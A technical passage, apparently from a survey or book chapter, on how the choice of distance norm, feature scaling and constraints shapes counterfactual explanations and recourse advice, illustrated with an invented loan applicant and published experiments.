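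Wachter and colleagues compared the two norms in 2017 on the law school data. With an L2 distance scaled by the spread of each feature, the counterfactuals for all five students changed both the earlier grade average and the entrance exam mark. With a scaled L1 distance, none of the grade averages changed. The counterfactual exam marks hardly differed between the two runs. For the student with the lowest mark, 18.3, L2 gave a mark of 34.1 and a grade average of 2.9 instead of 2.7, while L1 gave a mark of 34.9 and left the grade average unchanged. The runs also used different measures of spread, so the norm wasn't the only difference, but the pattern is the one expected from the geometry.

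Searching in spheres can spread the changes over many more features when the data has more of them. For a logistic regression on the Adult dataset, *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) reports that Growing Spheres, which samples candidates in ever larger spheres around the person, changed 14 features on average. DiCE, whose distance term is a form of L1, changed 2.19. The largest change to a numerical feature was also bigger on average with Growing Spheres (1.07 against 0.78), even though it spread the changes over more features.

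### When L1 changes one feature and when it changes several

Practitioners often choose L1 because they want short explanations. Wachter and colleagues recommended it partly because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes a counterfactual easier to communicate. A later section discusses whether short explanations are also better for the person who received the decision.

With a linear score and no limits on the changes, the L1 answer needs to change only one feature. If a unit of change in debt adds more points than a unit in income, moving some of the change from income to debt raises the score without altering the distance, so a slightly smaller total change would be enough. This holds until all the change is in debt. If two features tie for the most points per unit, every split between them is equally near, and a solver may return a mixture.

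Limits on how far each feature can change produce answers that change more features. Suppose the applicant can repay at most £10,000. That 2-unit change adds 1.0 points, so income, the next best feature, must rise by half a unit, or £5,000, to add the remaining 0.2. The distance is 2.5 instead of 2.4. With a linear score and a separate cap on each feature, there is an L1 answer that uses the features in order of points per unit, takes each to its cap, and stops partway through the last one. The number of changed features then depends on how tight the caps are.

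A curved decision boundary can have the same effect without caps. At the nearest accepted profile, every changed feature must add points at the same rate per unit, and no unchanged feature may add them faster, because shifting some of the change to a faster feature would shorten the distance. A linear score has fixed rates, so two features can share the top rate only by coincidence. If the score is curved, the rates shift as the profile changes and can become equal.

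Suppose the lender gave less credit for each further repayment, so that cutting the debt by r units added 0.6r − 0.05r² points. Repayments add 0.6 points per unit at first, more than income does, but the rate falls by 0.1 with each unit. After 2 units it is 0.4, the same as for income. By then the applicant has gained 1.0 points, and half a unit of income adds the last 0.2. The answer is again £10,000 less debt and £5,000 more income, at a distance of 2.5. Repaying debt alone would take 2.54 units.

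Curvature in the other direction favours changing a single feature. If each further unit added more points than the last, and the score as a whole were convex, the highest score in any diamond would always be at one of its corners, so a one-feature answer would always be among the nearest.

Wachter and colleagues used the L1 norm to find counterfactuals for a small neural network that predicted diabetes risk from eight variables. Two of their three examples changed only the insulin level, and the third changed both insulin and plasma glucose.

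Some rules require several changes under any distance. If a lender approves only people with an income of at least £35,000 and a debt of at most £12,000, an applicant who fails both conditions would have to change both. Decision trees and random forests consist of rules like this.

The search itself can also add changes that aren't in the L1 minimum. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) used the penalty form with an L1 term and found that too large a weight on the prediction loss gives answers that are no longer sparse. This can happen in the applicant's case even though the true minimum changes only the debt. A standard algorithm for such objectives repeatedly shifts each feature in proportion to the points it adds, then pulls every feature back towards its original value by the same fixed amount. If λ is 10, the first shift in late payments is 7.2 times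 the pull, so late payments stay changed after the first round, as do income and debt. Income and late payments take dozens more rounds to return to their original values, and a search that stops early returns changes to all three.

Exact solvers have a milder version of the problem. For example, Karimi and colleagues' MACE paper uses L1 to explain a logistic regression's prediction that a borrower would default. The nearest counterfactual raised his latest payment from $40 to $1,448 and lowered his latest bill from $370 to $368. The $2 change is probably a by-product of the solver's tolerance, which allows any profile close enough to the minimum.

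### Counting features directly

Minimising L0 guarantees the fewest changed features, but it ignores the size of the changes. A counterfactual with an income of £60,000 and one with an income of £6 million can both be one change away from the applicant, and a solver that minimises only L0 may return either. Many counterfactuals tie in this way, so the solver needs a second criterion to choose among them.

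One way to supply it is to make the count a limit and minimise something else. The survey of recourse by Karimi and colleagues writes this as ‖δ‖₀ ≤ s, and points out that it leaves the objective free. If the applicant's lender minimises L2 and allows at most s changes, the answers are:

| Limit s | Nearest accepted change | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt −£12,000 | 2.40 |
| 2 | Income +£11,700, debt −£7,300 | 1.87 |
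| 3 | Income +£9,600, debt −£6,000, 0.72 fewer late payments | 1.70 |

Changing a second feature shortens the distance by 0.53, and changing a third shortens it by only another 0.17. A lender could show the applicant this table and let them choose.

A limit of s changed features is easy to apply when the score is linear, because the best features to change are the s with the largest weights. In general, enforcing the limit is NP-hard. There are 1,140 ways to choose 3 features out of 20, and more than 2 million ways to choose 5 out of 50. Many researchers therefore use the L1 norm in place of the count. *S-CFE* (Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the limit inside a gradient search. After each step, it keeps the s changes that matter most and resets the other features to their original values.

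One experiment on neural networks limited counterfactuals to two changed features, using a dataset of house prices with 12 features and one of wines with 13. A rival method that used the elastic net, a sum of L1 and squared L2, changed about 7 features on both. The counterfactuals with fewer changes were little or no further away in L2 distance. On the house data they were 2.59 to 3.64 away, depending on the variant of the search, against 3.50 for the elastic net. On the wine data they were 3.31 to 4.04 away, against 3.21.

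On linear models, with a limit of one change, the limited search gave answers at least 50% further away than those of an L1-based method, which changed 1.13 features on average on the house data and 1.37 on the wine data. The limit can't explain most of the extra distance on the house data, because an average of 1.13 means that at least 87% of the L1 answers already changed just one feature. The cause is more likely the gradient search or the terms that pull its answers towards typical cases. The features in these linear tests were 8 principal components into which Sadiku and colleagues had compressed the data. Each component is a weighted blend of the original measurements, so changing one can mean changing nearly everything about a house.

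Sadiku and colleagues' method also allows exponents between 0 and 1 as a compromise. With p = ½, the distance is the sum of the square roots of the changes, and the diamond's sides bend inwards so that its corners become spikes. In the example with diminishing credit for repayments, the two-feature answer now has a distance of √2 + √0.5 ≈ 2.12 and the debt-only answer √2.54 ≈ 1.59, so changing one feature is preferred, where L1 changed two. But the objective has several local minima. Raising income by £30,000 is one of them, because the square root makes even a small first change to any other feature add disproportionately to the distance. A search that starts near that answer will stay there.

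"As few changes as possible" also has two meanings, which *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* separates. Some methods find the smallest number of features to change. Others find a set from which no feature can be dropped, which may be larger. Suppose the applicant's income could rise by at most £20,000 and only two late payments could come off the file. Neither change is enough alone (0.8 and 0.6 points), but together they are, so neither can be dropped. This set is still not the smallest, because changing debt alone would have been enough.

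### Mixing the norms

MACE, the solver-based method from the previous section, accepts a weighted sum:

d = α‖δ‖₀ + β‖δ‖₁ + γ‖δ‖∞

Karimi and colleagues use the L0 term to limit how many features change, the L1 term to limit the average change, and the L∞ term to limit the largest change. They weight these terms by α, β and γ respectively, and require (α + β)/J + γ = 1, where J is the number of features, to keep the distance d between 0 and 1. Their later survey adds an L2 term.

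If the distance for the applicant combines only the number of features changed and the largest change, then d = α × (features changed) + (largest change). Cutting debt alone has a distance of α + 2.4, changing income and debt by 1.33 units each has a distance of 2α + 1.33, and changing all three features by one unit each has a distance of 3α + 1. If α is below 0.33, the nearest counterfactual changes all three features. Between 0.33 and 1.07 it is about £13,300 more income and £6,700 less debt, and above 1.07 it is the £12,000 cut in debt. A lender that chooses α therefore decides how many changes the applicant is told about, and there is no obvious way to choose the right value.

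Even a small amount of squared L2 can undo the sparsity of L1, because the squared penalty on a tiny change is almost zero. If we add μ times the squared L2 distance to the applicant's L1 distance, the counterfactual changes income as well as debt once μ exceeds about 0.05, and also late payments once μ exceeds about 0.19. This is one reason the elastic net changes 7 features.

Categorical features, such as occupation, have no arithmetic difference. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, handles them much as MACE does. It counts any change of category as 1 and rescales each numerical feature so that its full range is also 1. Under L1, a new occupation then adds as much distance as moving income from the lowest value in the data to the highest. Under L∞, one change of category puts the profile at distance 1, the maximum possible, and every other feature can then take any value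 in its range without increasing the distance. An L∞ search will therefore avoid changing categories whenever numerical changes can produce the desired decision.

When the features are all yes/no, every change has size 1. L1 equals the number of changed features (L0) and L2 is its square root, so all three select the same counterfactuals. L∞ can't distinguish between changed profiles, because they are all at distance 1. Papantonis and Belle (2022), in *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models*, apply this to decision trees by treating each test in the tree, such as "debt is at most £12,000", as a yes/no feature. With equal weights, their L1 distance counts the tests whose answers change. This differs from L0 on the original features, because a single large change in income can cross several thresholds and so change several tests.

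### What the norm costs to compute

Exact solvers can handle all of these distances with linear constraints, except L2. L∞ needs only one extra variable, which the solver minimises and which must be at least as large as every change. L0 needs an on/off switch for each feature, and the feature may change only when its switch is on.

The norm also affects how long a solver takes. In the 2020 tests of MACE on the Adult data, explaining one decision of a small neural network took an average of 1.2 hours under L0, 2 hours under L∞ and 9.5 hours under L1, but times varied greatly between people. On a random forest, the same solver took about a minute under all three norms, and L0 was the slowest.

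For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new case the label of the most similar stored example, the search is easy under L2 but hard under L1. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that the L1 search is NP-hard even when the classifier stores just one example of each class. Under L2, which is straight-line distance, the boundary between two examples is a flat plane, so the formula g ÷ ‖w‖* solves the problem directly.

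### Changing a person's age

In their 2020 experiments, Karimi and colleagues also measured how much the norm affects the explanations people would receive. They used MACE to explain a random forest's decisions for the 500 people in the Adult sample under L0, L1 and L∞, and counted how many counterfactuals changed the person's age. They then repeated the search for the people affected, with age fixed.

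| | L0 | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose nearest counterfactual changed their age | 13.2% | 20.4% | 84.4% |
| Average rise in their distance when age had to stay the same | 9.0% | 100.3% | 32.8% |

Each average rise covers only the people whose counterfactual had changed their age, which was 66 people under L0, 102 under L1 and 422 under L∞. Everyone else's counterfactual stays the same, so the average rise across all 500 people would be about 1% under L0, 20% under L1 and 28% under L∞.

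Under L0, the age changes mostly came from ties. Changing two features instead of one raises the distance by 100%, so an average rise of 9% means that most of the 66 people probably had another answer with just as few changes. For 19 of them, that answer changed only capital gains, and for 8 it changed only occupation. Some of the original answers required people to become younger. When Karimi and colleagues ruled out only reductions in age, all 18 people affected under L0 got a new answer at the same distance.

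The evidence that the forest relied on age is strongest under L1. When age was not allowed to change, the nearest counterfactual for those 102 people was on average twice as far away. Karimi and colleagues conclude that the forest's predictions are strongly correlated with age, and suggest that counterfactuals could help reveal such unfairness.

The 84.4% under L∞ needs more caution. An L∞ search avoids changing categorical features, which make up six of the dataset's twelve, so age is one of only six features left to change. Once any of those six has moved, the others can move as far without increasing the distance, whether or not this helps. Some of the 422 answers may therefore include an age change that had no effect on the decision. But the 32.8% rise shows that the age change did affect the decision for many people.

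The norm matters less when the search has fewer profiles to choose from. Karimi and colleagues ran the same test with a method that returns the nearest real person with a favourable prediction. That person's age differed from the original person's in 78.8% of cases under L0, 92.0% under L1 and 95.6% under L∞, because two real people seldom differ in only one feature.

An auditor checking this forest for age discrimination could thus report that age came up in 13% or 84% of explanations for the same model and the same people, depending on the norm. That share means little unless the auditor also names the norm and gives the distance to the nearest counterfactual that leaves age unchanged.

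## Putting different features on one scale

The units in the previous section (£10,000 of income, £5,000 of debt, one late payment) acted as an exchange rate, putting £10,000 more income as far from the applicant as £5,000 less debt. Any distance that adds up or compares changes in different features needs such a rate, but L0 doesn't because it only counts how many features change. For the invented applicant, the rate determines whether the lender mentions late payments, debt or income.

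### Four exchange rates, three answers

With a linear score and no caps, changing only one feature is enough to minimise L1 distance, so the three candidates are earning £30,000 more, repaying £12,000, or having four fewer late payments. The table gives their distances under four choices of unit.

| One unit of income, debt and late payments | Income +£30,000 | Debt −£12,000 | Four fewer late payments | Nearest |
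|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000, £1,000, 1 | 30 | 12 | 4 | Late payments |
| £10,000, £10,000, 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 | Debt |
| Median absolute deviation: £10,000, £5,000, 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 4 | Debt |
| Standard deviation: £25,000, £8,000, 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | Income |

The first two rows differ only in whether the lender stores money in thousands or tens of thousands of pounds, yet this changes the advice from "four fewer late payments" to "pay off £12,000". The last two rows divide each change by a measure of how much the feature varies among the lender's customers, and their advice also differs.

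The search always changes the feature with the largest product of two numbers: the points by which £1,000 or one late payment changes the score, and the size of the unit used to measure distance. The model fixes the first number, and whoever sets up the search picks the second. For any feature that affects the score, some choice of units makes changing that feature the nearest counterfactual, so a lender that is free to choose the units can choose which feature applicants are advised to change.

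L2 answers shift gradually as the unit of money changes, instead of jumping. When money is measured in £1,000s, the L2 answer is about £470 more income, £1,180 less debt and 3.5 fewer late payments. When it is measured in £10,000s, the answer is £3,840 more income, £9,600 less debt and 0.3 fewer late payments.

### Dividing by the median absolute deviation

The most influential choice of unit comes from Wachter and colleagues, who divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). This is the median distance of a feature's values from their own median. For feature k, over all people i in the data,

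MADₖ = medianᵢ |xᵢₖ − medianⱼ(xⱼₖ)|

and the distance is the MAD-weighted L1,

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

Suppose the lender has five customers, earning £15,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £85,000. The median is £30,000. The distances from it are £15,000, £10,000, £0, £10,000 and £55,000, and the MAD is the median of these distances, £10,000. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is about £25,000.

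Wachter and colleagues give three reasons for their formula. Dividing by spread lets the search make large changes to features that vary a lot in the population. The L1 sum tends to leave most features unchanged, as the previous section showed. The MAD is also more robust to outliers than the standard deviation. If the top earner made £50,000 instead of £85,000, the standard deviation would fall to about £12,800, while the MAD would stay at £10,000.

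That robustness matters for the applicant because, under standard deviation scaling, the incomes of a few very high earners among the lender's customers can change the applicant's advice. They can push the standard deviation of income past £20,000, the point at which the advice switches from debt to income. For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the standard deviation is about 1.48 times the MAD, and if every feature had that ratio, the two scalings would give the same advice. Here debt (1.6) and late payments (1.5) come close, but income has a ratio of 2.5 because of its long tail.

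Wachter and colleagues also defend L1 for counterfactuals that help people check their file for mistakes. They consider it sensible to treat mistakes in different fields as independent draws from a Laplace distribution, which corresponds to L1. But this argument would favour dividing each change by the typical size of a *mistake* in that field, which could be very different from the spread across customers.

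Russell describes the MAD-weighted distance as scale-free "in some limited sense". If the lender switches from pounds to pence, the change and the MAD both grow a hundredfold, so their ratio stays the same. But the distance does change if the lender stores income as a logarithm, as analysts often do for quantities with long tails. For the five customers, the MAD of the natural logarithm of income is 0.405. Doubling an income adds 0.693 to its logarithm, so going from £30,000 to £60,000 is now a distance of 0.693 ÷ 0.405 = 1.7, instead of 3. That is less than the 2.4 for repaying £12,000, so the applicant's explanation is now about income, even though every score is unchanged.

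### The law school experiment

In Wachter and colleagues' experiment on real data, the five law students' entrance exam marks run from 18.3 to 48.0, while grade averages before law school normally run from 0 to about 4. Without scaling, a difference of one grade point counts as much as a difference of one exam mark, although one grade point covers about a quarter of the grade scale.

The unscaled L2 search therefore moved the grade average much too far. For the student with the highest exam mark, whose grade average was 3.7, it proposed −1.6. For the student with the lowest mark, whose average was 2.7, it proposed 8.4.

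Dividing by the standard deviation brought all the grade averages back into a possible range. However, the printed formula divides the squared change by the standard deviation, when it should divide by the variance (the squared standard deviation). Switching from pounds to pence would multiply the squared change by 10,000 but the standard deviation by only 100, so the choice of units would still affect the answer.

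The scaled L1 search from the previous section, which left every grade average unchanged, used the MAD weights. Its answers were:

| Student | Grade average | Exam mark | Exam mark in the counterfactual | Race in the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white) | 3.1 | 39.0 | 34.0 | Unchanged |
| 2 (white) | 3.7 | 48.0 | 32.4 | Unchanged |
| 3 (Black) | 3.3 | 28.0 | 33.5 | White |
| 4 (Black) | 2.4 | 28.5 | 35.8 | White |
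| 5 (white) | 2.7 | 18.3 | 34.9 | Unchanged |

The 2017 preprint has different tables. They cover four students, none of them Black, and use only L2. The unscaled search gave grade averages between 1.2 and 4.4. With scaling by the standard deviation, only one student's average changed, from 3.9 to 3.8. No final answer in the preprint changes race, so the finding that made the experiment well known is only in the published version.

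The diabetes example also differs between the versions. The preprint describes a plain L1 distance and ten input variables, while the published paper describes a MAD-weighted L1 distance and eight. Yet the three sample explanations are identical to the last decimal. Two of them change only an insulin level and could match by coincidence, since reaching a given score by changing one feature takes the same value under any distance. The third changes two features, and a different scaling would normally alter how much each one changes. The authors probably corrected the description without rerunning the experiment, in which case the examples give no evidence about how the two distances differ.

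### Yes/no features have no useful MAD

The law school data records race as 1 for Black students and 0 for everyone else. To avoid meaningless values in between, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once for each of the two values and kept the nearer result. Capping race between 0 and 1 would not have been enough, because some of the preprint's counterfactuals had race values of 0.49 and 0.53. But choosing the nearer result requires a distance between the two race values.

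We can't use the MAD to set a weight for race, because it is 0. According to Russell, 6% of the people in the data are Black, so 94% of the column is zeros. The median is therefore 0, and so is the median distance from it. The same happens for any yes/no feature unless the two answers are exactly equally common. Dividing by zero leaves the weight undefined. If we treat it as infinite, the search would change race only when no counterfactual left it unchanged. Both Black students' counterfactuals did change race, so the experiment must either have used a finite weight or have found no counterfactual with race unchanged.

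Numerical features can have the same problem. If more than half of a lender's customers have never paid late, which seems likely, the MAD of the number of late payments is 0.

Russell replaces the MAD of a yes/no feature with its standard deviation times Φ⁻¹(3/4) ≈ 0.674. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its centre, so multiplying by this constant gives the MAD of a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The value printed in the paper is 1.48, which is the reciprocal and converts a MAD to a standard deviation instead. Changing a feature that 6% of people have, which has a standard deviation of 0.237, adds 6.2 to the distance with 0.674 but only 2.8 with 1.48. Using the printed value makes every yes/no change count less than half as much, relative to changes in income or debt, as Russell's reasoning implies.

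Some fields, like those in the FICO credit data, mix numbers with codes. For these, Russell computes the MAD from the ordinary numbers only, since codes such as −9 would distort it. When a counterfactual replaces a code with a number, he measures that number's distance from the feature's median, so moving from "no record" to the median adds only the distance for leaving the code.

Software needs a rule for a zero MAD. According to its documentation, DiCE, a widely used open-source library for counterfactuals, "returns a practical value instead". When a user supplies only the names and ranges of the features and no data, DiCE sets every MAD to 1 by default. Such defaults can determine the advice an applicant receives. Suppose late payments range from 0 to 8, and the software rescales them to run from 0 to 1, then replaces a zero MAD with 1. Four fewer late payments would be a distance of 0.5,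 compared with 2.4 for the debt, so the explanation would cite late payments.

### Categories

Features such as occupation and type of housing have no numerical scale. Most models receive them in one-hot encoding, which uses a 0/1 variable for each possible value and sets exactly one of them to 1. A new occupation changes one variable from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so an L1 distance computed on these variables counts this as 2 unless the designer corrects for it.

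Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced DiCE in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. DiCE lets the switches take fractional values during the search and adds a large penalty if they don't sum to 1. After the search, it turns on the switch with the highest value. Because fractional values such as 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 also sum to 1, the final profile may differ from the one the search scored, so it needs checking against the model again.

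Mothilal and colleagues set the distance to 1 if a category changes and 0 if it doesn't. They rejected measures based on how common each category is, because a new degree is hard to get no matter how many people have one. Russell's weights do depend on frequency, so switching to a rare category adds more distance.

The same objection applies to the numerical half of DiCE's distance, which divides by the MAD and so also depends on how values are spread among other people. The DiCE tutorial *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* shows the effect on the Adult income data. After DiCE has rescaled both features to run from 0 to 1, its default weights are about 7 for age and three times as much for weekly working hours. Ages in the data run from 17 to 90 and hours from 1 to 99, so making someone 10 years older adds about one unit of distance, as does having them work 5 more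 hours a week. The tutorial concedes that this "may sound odd", explains that the weights reflect how diverse the values are, and shows users how to set their own. A later section considers whether such a spread reflects one person's effort at all.

The relative weight of numerical and categorical changes also depends on how a method combines them. DiCE averages numerical and categorical changes separately. The Adult data, as Mothilal and colleagues prepared it, has two numerical features and six categorical ones. If we add the two averages, moving one number by one MAD counts as 1/2 and changing one category counts as 1/6. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, weight each average by the share of features of that type, so both changes count as 1/8. They also point out that a user without training data cannot compute a MAD.

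### Dividing by the range: Gower distance

A simpler scaling divides each numerical change by the feature's range, the gap between the highest and lowest values in the data. Gower distance, which dates from 1971, combines this with the 0-or-1 rule for categories and takes the average. As Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, a software package for the R language, write it out, for p features:

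d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σₖ δₖ, where δₖ = |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ rangeₖ for a number, and 0 or 1 for a category

The result always lies between 0 and 1, and a feature causes a division by zero only if everyone in the data has the same value for it. Some methods skip the averaging. This doesn't change which profile is nearest, but it does change how much the distance counts relative to a penalty for missing the target.

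The weakness of dividing by the range is that it depends on only two people, those with the highest and lowest values. Suppose the lender's customers have incomes from £15,000 to £85,000, debts from £0 to £30,000 and between 0 and 8 late payments. Before averaging, the distance is 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43 for earning £30,000 more, 0.40 for repaying £12,000 and 0.50 for having four fewer late payments. Repaying debt has the smallest distance, so the lender suggests that to the applicant. If a new customer who earns £115,000 then joins, the income range grows to £100,000 and the distance for earning £30,000 more falls to 0.30. Every applicant like this one is now advised to earn £30,000 more instead of repaying £12,000.

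As the previous section showed, range scaling also gives numerical changes little weight compared with categorical ones. The DiCE tutorial replaces the MAD weights for age and working hours with a weight of 1, which amounts to dividing by the range. In most of the resulting counterfactuals, both features move to their extreme values.

The What-If Tool, which returns the nearest real person with a different prediction, uses a variant of Gower distance. According to Dandl and colleagues, it divides numbers by their standard deviation. For a changed category, its distance is the probability that two people picked at random from the data have the same value. Here is how three of these rules treat a change in a yes/no feature that 6% of people have, and in one that 40% have:

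| Rule | Held by 6% | Held by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Russell (standard deviation × 0.674) | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Gower distance, before averaging | 1 | 1 |
| What-If Tool | 0.89 | 0.52 |

The rows use different units, so distances can only be compared within a row. Changing the lopsided feature counts as roughly twice as far as changing the other under Russell's rule and the What-If Tool's, but the two changes are equally far under Gower distance.

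Researchers still use Gower distance to measure effort. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) compared the distances facing privileged and unprivileged groups, such as men and women, in 3,357 counterfactuals from five datasets, four of them on credit. The gap between the groups differed significantly between search methods. It was largest with the method that looks up the nearest real person and close to zero with an evolutionary search. The paper treats the distance as reflecting "physical or financial effort". But a few very high incomes or debts make the range huge, so ordinary differences in money almost vanish from the total. If one group had to find several thousand pounds more than the other, that might barely change the comparison.

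### Counting in percentiles

Ustun and colleagues avoid units altogether by measuring how far a person moves in the ranking of the population. Write Q(v) for the share of people whose value is v or lower. Their *maximum percentile shift* is the largest move in any one feature:

cost = maxₖ |Qₖ(x′ₖ) − Qₖ(xₖ)|

Suppose raising the applicant's income from £30,000 to £40,000 moves it from the 50th percentile to the 70th, cutting debt from £15,000 to £10,000 moves it from the 75th to the 50th, and reducing late payments from four to three moves them from the 90th to the 80th. Together these changes bring the score to exactly 0, and their distance is 0.25, the largest of the three percentile shifts. Storing income as a logarithm would not affect this, because applicants would still rank in the same order. By default, a one-percentile move counts equally for every feature. Ustun and colleagues state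 this as an assumption, and suggest that an expert could replace it with judgements about which features are harder to change.

They recommend this cost for auditing a model because the result is easy to interpret. If someone's lowest possible cost is 0.25, every allowed set of changes that gets them approved moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. An auditor can also answer several questions from one audit with loose limits. For example, to find how many people would lose their recourse if nobody could move a feature by more than 50 percentiles, the auditor counts the people whose lowest cost is above 0.5.

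Ustun and colleagues' 2019 paper reports two such audits of logistic regressions. In the first, they trained several models on data from 30,000 credit card customers, each with a stronger penalty that pushes the model to use fewer features. The prediction error hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost all recourse. The median covers only people who still had recourse, so it understates how much harder recourse became for customers as a whole. The researchers traced the loss of recourse to a feature that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted, and they suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

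The second audit used data on 150,000 borrowers. One model was trained on a full sample and the other on the same sample without anyone under 35, a simplified version of how lenders' data leaves out young people without a credit history. Ustun and colleagues set both thresholds to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost rose from 0.14 under the first model to 0.66 under the second, which means a typical young adult would have had to move some feature by two thirds of the population. The differences were smaller for other age groups.

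Both audits cover only linear models. Cavus and Yardimci's 2026 study added random forests and gradient boosting, and found that the gap between groups did not differ significantly across model types. However, it measured Gower distance, so its figures aren't comparable with these percentiles.

The maximum percentile shift is a poor guide for advice, because, like L∞, it ignores every change smaller than the largest. For lists of suggested changes, Ustun and colleagues use the *total log-percentile shift*, which adds up a term for each feature. As printed, the term is log[(1 − Q(x′)) ÷ (1 − Q(x))]. This is negative for any upward move, so a search for the lowest cost would favour the biggest increases. With the fraction turned over, it works as they intend:

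cost = Σₖ log[(1 − Qₖ(xₖ)) ÷ (1 − Qₖ(x′ₖ))]

The fraction is the share of people above the applicant before the change divided by the share above them after it. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves that share, from 10% to 5%, so the distance is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Going from the 50th to the 55th gives a distance of log(0.50 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.11. The same five-percentile change is more than six times as large on this scale near the top, which matches Ustun and colleagues' aim that changes should get harder for people who already rank high.

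The corrected formula works for income, but it gives a negative cost for debt, which the applicant needs to reduce. Taking the absolute value only partly fixes this, because a fall from the 10th to the 5th percentile of debt would then have a cost of only log(0.95 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.05, although it puts the person among the least indebted 5%. Using the share of people with *less* debt instead gives log(0.10 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.69 again.

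Yes/no features are awkward here too. If 6% of applicants have a guarantor, getting one moves a person from the 94th percentile to the 100th, a maximum percentile shift of 0.06. This makes rare features the easiest to change, the reverse of Russell's rule. The log version divides by 1 − 1 = 0, so it gives an infinite distance to this change and to any other move to the highest value in the data. Ustun and colleagues' sample lists include finding a guarantor for some people, so their software presumably adjusts the formula at the top of the scale.

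## Which altered profiles are allowed

The distance function ranks only the altered profiles in the search space, X. Restricting X can change an applicant's counterfactual as much as changing the norm or the units can. In the section on norms, for example, capping repayments at £10,000 added £5,000 to the income in the invented applicant's counterfactual.

Lenders have two separate reasons to exclude an altered profile. The profile is not actionable if the particular applicant cannot reach it, and it is implausible if such a case cannot occur or rarely does.

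### What this person can change

Karimi and colleagues separate features that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from immutable ones, such as birthplace. Features in a third group change only as a result of something else. A credit score, for example, rises when someone keeps up regular debt payments. The applicant's late payments are also in this group, because only time removes them.

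Some features, such as age, can change in only one direction. Other limits depend on the rest of the profile. For example, a person on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit. A solver can take each limit as a logical condition, such as "new age ≥ old age".

These limits improve advice but can hide grounds for complaint. If Wachter and colleagues had held race fixed in the law school experiment, the explanations for the two Black students would not have shown that race affected their predictions. A lender that wants to offer both advice and an explanation therefore needs to run two searches, one with the limits and one without.

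### What could exist

The weakest plausibility test checks that the profile is valid data. Each value must lie in its permitted range, and the encoding must be consistent. For example, an ordered feature such as education is often encoded as a series of yes/no variables ("at least school", "at least a degree", "at least a doctorate"). Each variable can be "yes" only if all the earlier ones are, so only four of the eight possible combinations are valid.

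A stricter test requires the whole profile to lie where the data is dense. A debt of £3,000 and four late payments may each be common even if few customers have both. The strictest test requires x′ to be a real person's profile from the data, or close to a typical one.

An altered profile can be plausible but not actionable. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a Middle Eastern PhD student who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. A profile with a different birthplace is realistic, because plenty of similar students from other countries get visas, but the student cannot change where they were born. The invented applicant could instead reach a profile that is actionable but implausible. If they used savings to repay £12,000, they would have four late payments and almost no debt, a combination that may match nobody the lender has dealt with.

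An altered profile in a region with little data can be a poor recommendation even if the model approves it. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2020) point out in *FACE* that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data is sparse, especially near the decision boundary. An applicant who follows the advice may therefore get the loan and then default.

### The same formula fools classifiers

A distance such as L1 measures how much each feature changes and ignores relationships between features. Minimising it without limits on the features can produce impossible values, such as the grade average of 8.4 in the law school experiment. Capping each feature prevents these values but still allows impossible combinations.

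Attackers use the same gap to fool classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, often so slightly that a person would not notice. In a well-known case, an image classifier labelled a 3-D-printed turtle a rifle. Attackers find such examples by looking for the smallest change that flips the output. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They noted that most attacks change many variables slightly instead of changing a few, and that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that x′ must come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as being close to x.

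For a linear score, the overlap is exact. DeepFool, a standard attack, changes the input by

δ = −(f(x) ÷ ‖w‖²) × w

where w holds the points that one unit of each feature adds and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. For the applicant, f(x) is −1.2 and ‖w‖² is 0.5, so δ is 2.4 times w, which is exactly the L2 counterfactual from the section on norms.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that the penalty method and the attacks DeepFool and C&W give the same answer on locally linear models with suitable settings. Otherwise, the gap between their answers has an upper bound, which shrinks as a person's score approaches the target. For the penalty method, the suitable setting is a weight on the distance that approaches zero. The non-zero value they print does not satisfy their own formula, and for this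 applicant it would move every feature in the wrong direction. They also showed that an attack restricted to realistic inputs has the same objective as C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method with the same restriction, if both use the same model of the data and every feature may change. Requiring plausibility therefore does not distinguish explanations from attacks.

Researchers disagree about what distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in what the features mean to people, who can understand a change in income but not a change in thousands of pixel values. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that there are also attacks on tabular data and meaningful counterfactuals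 for images. He argues that the model must be wrong about an adversarial example but may be right about a counterfactual, so a perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A lesser difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual has to be the nearest one to the original input, whereas an adversarial example only has to be near enough. A counterfactual that is not the nearest may include an irrelevant change, such as a change of gender, which the person would then take for a cause.

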